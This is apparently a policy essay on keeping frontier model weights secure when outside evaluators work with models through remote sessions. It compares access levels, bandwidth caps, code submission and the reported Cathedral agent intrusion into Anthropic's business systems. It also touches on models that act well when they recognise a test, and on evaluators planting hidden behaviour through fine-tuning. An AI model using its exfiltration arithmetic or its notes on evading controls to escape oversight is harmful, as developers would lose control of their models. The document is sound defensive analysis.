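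Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the company will maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections. Particular measures may change if the replacements are at least as strong, so Anthropic could replace its bandwidth limits or two-person approval. The company itself would judge whether a replacement is as strong, though it has promised to publish updates.

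The policy's recommendations for the industry go much further. Anthropic recommends that a developer should probably have security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL4 if its model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. It recommends the same level for a model that could automate AI research, and adds that even insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, should be unable to use such a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own, because if a careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

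By April 2026, Anthropic had launched ambitious research projects on security as part of its plans for models that automate AI research. It also plans to collect logs of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage by people or AI systems. Such a search might have caught Ding's uploads much sooner.

Critics object to the loss of firm commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and he describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. Outside researchers and regulators have more difficulty checking a flexible promise than a specific one.

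Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a comparably detailed account of its weight security in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, recommends RAND level SL2 for models that could give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations do not describe the controls in place.

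### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has more specific requirements. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its security measures apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

Each signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, as well as insiders. An appendix lists measures for protecting unreleased weights.

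| What the code asks | Closest measure that Anthropic reported in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A register of every device and place where weights are stored | Restricted storage locations |
| Alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Monitoring of access to weights |
| Encryption in storage and in transit, with decryption only into temporary memory | Encryption |
| Access only for the people and software that need it, enforced by MFA and audited at least every six months | Hardware keys and two-person approval |
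| Security review of software that can reach the weights | Extra reviews of sensitive code |
| Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on the rate of output | Bandwidth limits |
| Few people with access through interfaces that are not hardened | Temporary permissions |

An interface here means any software through which a person or program can reach the weights. Hardening it means restricting what can leave through it. A chat service that returns only text is easier to harden than a command line on the server, where a user might be able to read the whole weight file. A remote desktop could resemble either, depending on what its user can run and where the results can go.

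Any TRE operator would recognise the code's measures on MFA and account sharing. The code is less strict than SATRE about outbound traffic. It mentions an output limit only as one possible way to harden an interface and sets no figure, so a developer could apply a high limit and still follow the code's example.

Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This is sensible because data centres differ, but it lets developers interpret the objectives in their own favour. The code also exempts a model from the security commitment if somebody has already released a more capable model for download. A thief would then gain little by stealing the weaker model.

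### The Cathedral intrusion

On 26 October 2026, Cathedral, a small American startup, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's disbanded cost-cutting body, had founded the company months earlier. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral did the work under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for security flaws.

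The agents got in through software that Anthropic buys from other companies for administration, sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and messages on the workplace chat service Slack, including discussions of Anthropic's advanced models. Nobody has publicly identified the software suppliers or the flaws.

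Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. Abdullahi (2026) adds, in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights.

The claim about the weights comes only from Anthropic, but there is good reason to believe it. Cathedral sells security services and would have gained far more attention by announcing that it had reached the weights, yet it is not reported to have claimed this.

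Other parts of Anthropic's account are harder to assess. The company told the *Washington Post* that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to products from Anthropic's suppliers (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). If so, the 12-hour figure leaves out the unsuccessful part of the attempt. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, which suggests that the monitoring missed the rest. The company said it cut off access the same day and had no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws.

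Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules, withholding details of some of its tests and exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible. Both companies have commercial reasons for their accounts. Investors have valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

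The incident is weak evidence about the bandwidth limits and two-person approval, because Cathedral apparently never reached the systems they protect. It is better evidence about the surrounding software, because Cathedral got in through third-party applications. Three months earlier, Anthropic's July policy had named central control of such applications as a likely precaution against opportunistic theft of weights. An unnamed official in the Trump administration told the *Washington Post* that if such a new company could do this, China might not be far behind. A state would also have more use for what Cathedral found, since internal messages can show who works on a model and whom to target next.

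Discussions of advanced models can be valuable in themselves. Three months before the announcement, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the institute's five levels to the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems, and identified 44 ways to attack this knowledge. RAND explains that a developer can gather its weights in a few guarded places, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A bandwidth limit would not stop a short message from leaving, and someone could learn some insights from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An outside researcher's remote desktop could therefore expose a developer's methods even if it kept every weight on the server.

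## A remote session with model weights, control by control

Outside evaluators test what a developer's model can do, often before its release. Most of them only send prompts and read the answers, which is called black-box access. A session close to the weights would also let them read and change the model's activations, train the model further (fine-tuning), or inspect the weights themselves.

### What evaluators could learn

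*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. With prompts alone, the auditor can only collect answers and look for signs of pandering. If the auditor can also read the model's activations, they can test whether a simple program can use them to tell if a user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the program can't, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

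Changing activations can expose failures that ordinary prompts rarely trigger. Fine-tuning shows whether a model still has a dangerous ability that its developer trained it not to display. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

Raw weights matter mostly to people studying how a model reaches its answers. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers. They found that such studies often require both reading and changing a model's internals, while most tests of capability and safety need only prompts and answers, preferably after fine-tuning. The interviewees thought studies of internals could become very valuable for safety testing, but disagreed about how attainable that was.

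Even these studies rarely require a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any calculation on a model but cannot copy its weights. In their comparison, this access supports every model-testing technique that full access does. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build research interfaces. Their list of core features includes fine-tuning and the probability of each possible next word, but not access to the model's internals.

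*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with less access. It treats black-box access as the minimum necessary for an audit, notes that this avoids some risks of deeper access, and asks when an auditor needs more. For many audits, the model's outputs are enough. An auditor can find out whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men by giving it a large number of applications. The argument is weaker for a model that can recognise a test and behave well because of it. More prompts may then produce more good behaviour, while the activations offer a separate source of evidence.

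### Access in 2026

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. AL1 covers prompting the model and reading its answers, including versions without safety training. AL2 adds next-word probabilities and fine-tuning. AL3 adds activations, gradients and more flexible fine-tuning. They think developers could clearly provide AL2, but wrote in January that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access of the kind in AL3 on private models.

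*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three labels. The report, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, draws on 39 experts and had Google's support. It includes the weights themselves in AL3, but Charnock and colleagues do not, so a developer that promises "AL3 access" could mean access with or without the weights.

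Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as high when evaluators can read a model's internals and medium when they can only send prompts. They rate the risk of theft as medium, but the risk of tampering as high, when evaluators can change the internals. These ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates of theft. They recommend hardware keys, credentials that expire automatically, session logs and environments that block exports. They do not list a cap on how much data can leave in total.

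In September 2026 leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model come too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while the company is using the model internally.

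Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months.

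OpenAI offers its four assessors source code, training data and checkpoints (saved versions of a model), depending on what each assessment needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms and argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. One assessor, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse model internals. This goes beyond what Charnock and colleagues had found in January, though Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

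None of this necessarily includes the weight files. METR's agreement with OpenAI covers sampling from checkpoints, which means sending them prompts. Anthropic's employees need a second person's approval to reach the weights, so an evaluator with employee-like access would presumably need it too.

There appears to be no public report of a developer letting outsiders work with a private model's weights through a remote desktop. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar idea, "clean rooms", which are isolated physical or digital environments for analysing sensitive information. Evaluators still need the developer's consent. In September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

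### The proposal for pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes keeping some model weights inside a TRE, though it is mainly about the data used to train them. It starts from evidence that a biological model's abilities depend on its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model performed poorly on human viruses. After researchers fine-tuned it on human viruses, it became better at predicting which COVID-19 variants would escape immunity.

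The proposal sorts newly created data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. BDL-4 covers data about changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. Audit logs and limits on download rates begin at BDL-1, and hardware keys at BDL-2. Only BDL-3 and BDL-4 require a TRE.

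At those levels the TRE would also check how each user types and moves the mouse. This might have caught the borrowed accounts that Chinese hospitals blamed for the UK Biobank exports, because a colleague who has the password still types differently from the account's owner. But the system needs months of observation to learn each person's habits, so it might not work until an evaluator's four-month visit was nearly over.

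If researchers trained a model on high-hazard data inside the TRE, the operator would bar them from exporting its raw weights. The operator would have to let them use the weights without taking them away, as in a session on a developer's private model, even though the researchers had made these weights themselves.

The proposal acknowledges that such TREs would be expensive because they need secure computing on the scale of AI training. It calls for the US Congress to pay to build a shared platform, with user fees helping to run it. It also acknowledges that the successes of existing TREs have been outside large-scale AI training. One of its examples is DNAnexus, whose software UK Biobank used without an output check.

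### How long a copy would take

A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight. The table shows how long files of different sizes would take to leave the environment at three speeds. One gigabit per second is a fast office connection, and 10 megabits per second is roughly enough for smooth full-screen video. The third speed is the cap of one gigabyte a day.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | Under a cap of 1 GB a day |
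|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 1,000 days |
| Table of microdata | 200 MB | 1.6 seconds | 160 seconds | A fifth of one day's allowance |
| Fine-tuning adapter | 100 MB | 0.8 seconds | 80 seconds | A tenth of one day's allowance |
| One patient's record | 2 KB | Instantly | Instantly | Almost none of the allowance |

These figures assume that a thief uses the whole connection without a pause. Copying would take longer in practice, because real connections carry other traffic and have to resend lost data. A less precise copy, at half a byte per weight, would take 500 days under the cap instead of 1,000.

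Smaller models need lower caps. The largest version of Evo 2 has about 40 billion weights, so at one byte each, copying them under a cap of one gigabyte a day would take 40 days. The cap would hardly protect the data that make such a model dangerous, because viral genomes are so small. The genome of the COVID-19 virus has about 30,000 letters, which fit into 30 kilobytes.

A fine-tuning adapter is a small file of adjustments that changes a model's behaviour when loaded alongside the weights. An adapter for a private model is of little use to a thief without the model. An adapter that removes the model's safeguards is still confidential, because someone who had already stolen the weights could use it.

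For a single patient's record, the speed of the connection is irrelevant. A researcher can read a diagnosis at a glance and remember it.

Under the cap, a developer that discovered a theft of weights after 30 days would have lost 3% of the model, which is probably useless on its own. A thief who took the records of 3% of UK Biobank's participants would violate the privacy of 15,000 people, and stopping the thief then would not restore it.

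### The controls compared

Most of a TRE's controls would still be useful in a session on model weights, but several would need changes. The judgements below cover only the weights; documents, code and individual answers need separate protection.

| Control | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-only streaming | Carries over with changes | It keeps files off the user's device, but the picture also carries data, so a bandwidth cap has to include it |
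| Clipboard off | Carries over | It removes a channel that can move large amounts of text |
| File transfer off | Carries over | It removes the quickest way to take the whole model |
| No internet access from the desktop | Carries over | It prevents uploads that never pass through the user's device |
| IP allowlist | Carries over with changes | A university network admits too many machines, so the list should contain only terminals reserved for this work |
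| Managed device | Carries over with changes | A sealed terminal is safer than a laptop, where other software may record the screen |
| MFA | Carries over with changes | Each session should need a hardware key and a colleague's approval; neither stops an approved user from stealing |
| Output check by people | Does little | Nobody can read millions of numbers and recognise part of a model |
| Ban on phones | Does little | Photographs are far too slow for weights |
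| Bandwidth cap | New | It limits how much anyone can take, whoever they are |

Unlike the login controls, the cap doesn't depend on identifying the thief. It applies equally to an approved evaluator, a colleague with a borrowed account and an intruder with a stolen session token. If a separate network device enforces the cap, it can also remain in force when an attacker controls the gateway.

A cap of one gigabyte a day would make the remote desktop less pleasant to use. At 10 megabits per second, the picture alone would use up the gigabyte in about 13 minutes. Spread over an eight-hour day, a gigabyte allows about 280 kilobits per second, which is enough for text that changes now and then but not for smooth scrolling or animated charts. A developer could raise the cap to 10 gigabytes a day, but a thief could then copy the model in 100 days. Exempting the picture from the cap would be worse,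 because the picture could again carry a terabyte in 9.3 days.

The developer also needs to limit the total, in addition to the daily cap. Over the four months that Apollo Research's team will spend at OpenAI, a gigabyte a day adds up to about 120 gigabytes, or 12% of the example model. Ten evaluators with separate allowances could together take the whole model in 100 days, so the developer has to count all their sessions against one limit.

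### Code that runs beside the weights

Keeping files off the evaluator's own device solves only part of the problem, because evaluators need to run programs. If an evaluator can run any program on the machine that holds the weights, that program can probably read the weights and copy them within the environment. Only the remote desktop controls would then keep that copy from leaving the environment.

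A safer design puts the desktop and the model on separate machines, so the desktop never holds the weights. The evaluator writes code on the desktop, submits it to the model's machine, much as NDIF's users do, and studies the results on the desktop. The model's machine returns only permitted values, so the session's security depends mainly on which values are permitted.

That is hard to decide. Casper and colleagues write that withholding the weights is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to prevent someone from reconstructing a model. A small subset of the weights would probably be harmless, but certain values calculated from weights and activations could let someone work out the weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that even next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request, because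 an evaluator may need the values that worry the developer most.

Here the cap is a useful second defence, because it works even if the developer has misjudged which values are safe. To reconstruct a trillion independent numbers exactly, a thief has to take out about as much information as they contain, in whatever form. A thief who takes out only 120 gigabytes has less than one bit for each weight. That might be enough for a crude imitation, but not for an exact copy unless the weights contain far less information than their size suggests.

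Hurel and colleagues also recommend secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that hide their contents from the rest of the computer. An enclave can protect weights from a cloud company's administrators or from an intruder who has taken over the machine. It does not by itself restrain a program that the developer has approved to run inside it. According to the pathogen-data proposal, it may be impossible for enclaves to durably hide sensitive data from researchers who are working with them.

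Evaluators who can change a model could also insert hidden behaviour that later affects every user. Hurel and colleagues consider this the most serious danger across all the types of access they studied. The developer can largely avoid it by giving evaluators a temporary copy and deleting it afterwards. Until then, the copy needs the same protection as the original, and it may be more dangerous if fine-tuning has removed its safeguards.

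### Small secrets and the model's answers

The controls in the table would protect a developer's other secrets much less than they protect weights. A million lines of source code take up about 40 megabytes. At 10 megabits per second, that much data could leave in 32 seconds, and it would use 4% of the daily allowance. OpenAI's assessors may see source code and training data, so for them this problem is more immediate than the theft of weights.

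The best protection is to keep such material out of the session unless the test requires it. An evaluator measuring activations doesn't need the company's internal messages. But one investigating why a model behaves badly may need to know how the company trained it, and removing that information could ruin the evaluation.

Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply in effect that employees may be a greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. This is a good reason not to treat outsiders as uniquely dangerous. However, each evaluator adds to the number of people who know a secret, even if evaluators are at least as trustworthy as employees.

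The model's answers are also valuable, because a competitor who collects enough of them can train another model to imitate the original, a method called distillation. Hurel and colleagues recount that OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. A million answers of 300 words take up about 1.8 gigabytes, less than two days' allowance. Ordinary customers can collect answers too, so an evaluation session adds most to this risk if the model is unreleased or if the session reveals next-word probabilities.

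A single answer from the model can also be dangerous. Evaluators often test a version that does not refuse requests, because refusals can hide what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help with a cyberattack. The answer might fit on one screen, so a bandwidth cap would not stop it. The developer would have to rely on choosing evaluators carefully, logging their prompts and blocking requests unrelated to the agreed test.

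### Software that reads the screen

Pixel-only streaming seems to protect weights very well against a person copying them from the screen. If the screen shows 2,500 weights at a time, the example model would fill 400 million screens, and photographing them all at one per second, day and night, would take almost 13 years.

Software removes that human limit. A program on the evaluator's device can record every change in the picture, so the only firm limit is the amount of data in the stream. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte would take 9.3 days of continuous streaming, or about 28 days at eight hours a day. The picture would probably carry much less usable data than this, so copying a terabyte of weights would take longer. But a developer that relies on pixel-only streaming alone has no good reason to assume it would take years.

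Software that reads text from images makes a bigger difference to the theft of documents. The Google engineers whom prosecutors accuse of photographing hundreds of screens would once have had to read or retype the text themselves. Current AI models can transcribe pages of text from images in minutes and search it for anything valuable, so a thief can capture everything that appears on screen and decide later what matters.

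A sealed terminal like CASD's would make such recording much harder, provided the developer also supplied the monitor. Nobody would see a camera pointed at the monitor in an evaluator's home, so the terminal should be in a supervised room for the most sensitive sessions. This loses much of the convenience of remote access, although the room could be in the evaluator's own city.

### A stolen copy cannot be recalled

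In February 2023 Meta distributed the weights of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. Hurel and colleagues recount that the full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Even if Meta stopped approving new researchers, it could not retrieve the copies that strangers had downloaded.

A remote session would have been safer than sending the files, because the researchers would have had no copy to publish. But if a thief finished copying a private model through such a session, closing the account would not delete the thief's copy.

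For this reason, a developer should be less willing to rely on detection after the event than a TRE that holds ordinary social statistics. Logs are most useful while copying is still under way, and a low cap gives staff time to read them. Under a cap of one gigabyte a day, staff who reviewed the logs weekly would discover the theft before 1% of the example model had left. Without the cap, a thief copying at 1 gigabit per second would finish within the first morning.

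Charnock and colleagues think that technical and legal safeguards can probably control the risks of deeper access, and that the benefits might outweigh the remaining risks. Their case is persuasive for next-word probabilities and fine-tuning, which developers have already offered to some outsiders, but less so for raw weights, because the benefit over indirect access is small for most tests and nobody has publicly demonstrated a remote session that protects them. The decision also depends on how dangerous the model is. Turning away some useful research would be justified if the model could help design a pandemic virus.

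### When to submit code instead

Code submission is usually the better choice when evaluators can describe the calculation in advance and need only a small result. In the test for political pandering, for example, the auditor can write and debug the program on an open model, submit it to run on the private one, and receive a single figure for how often it guessed the user's politics correctly. Fine-tuning can work this way too. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an interface, without access to its weights.

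They also describe a proposal to give auditors complete access to mock versions of a model and its data. The auditors would develop their tests on the mock versions and then submit the tests to run on the real ones, much as OpenSAFELY's users start with dummy patient records. The proposal has a similar weakness, because a mock model may not have the behaviour the auditors are looking for. Bucknall and Trager found that researchers had dropped some projects because they needed the most capable models, the only ones that showed the behaviour they wanted to study.

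As with patient records, a remote desktop suits exploratory work better. An evaluator tracing the source of a strange answer may look at one layer, notice something unexpected and want to change a few activations immediately. If every step needed approval, an afternoon's work could take weeks.

The volume of data is another reason to work inside the environment. The largest Llama 3.1 model produces about 4 megabytes of activations for each token. Under a cap of one gigabyte a day, an evaluator could export activations for only about 240 tokens, which is less than a page of text. On a desktop inside the environment, the evaluator could analyse millions of tokens and use the daily gigabyte to export charts. The machine running the model would still have to limit what it sent to the desktop, but that limit could be much looser than the cap on exports.

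Few evaluators need to see the raw weights, and for those who do, visiting the developer is safer than either method. Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms on developers' premises and compare this to nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who travel to the facilities they examine. AI evaluators would have far fewer sites to visit, and the METR team at Anthropic already works in the company's offices.
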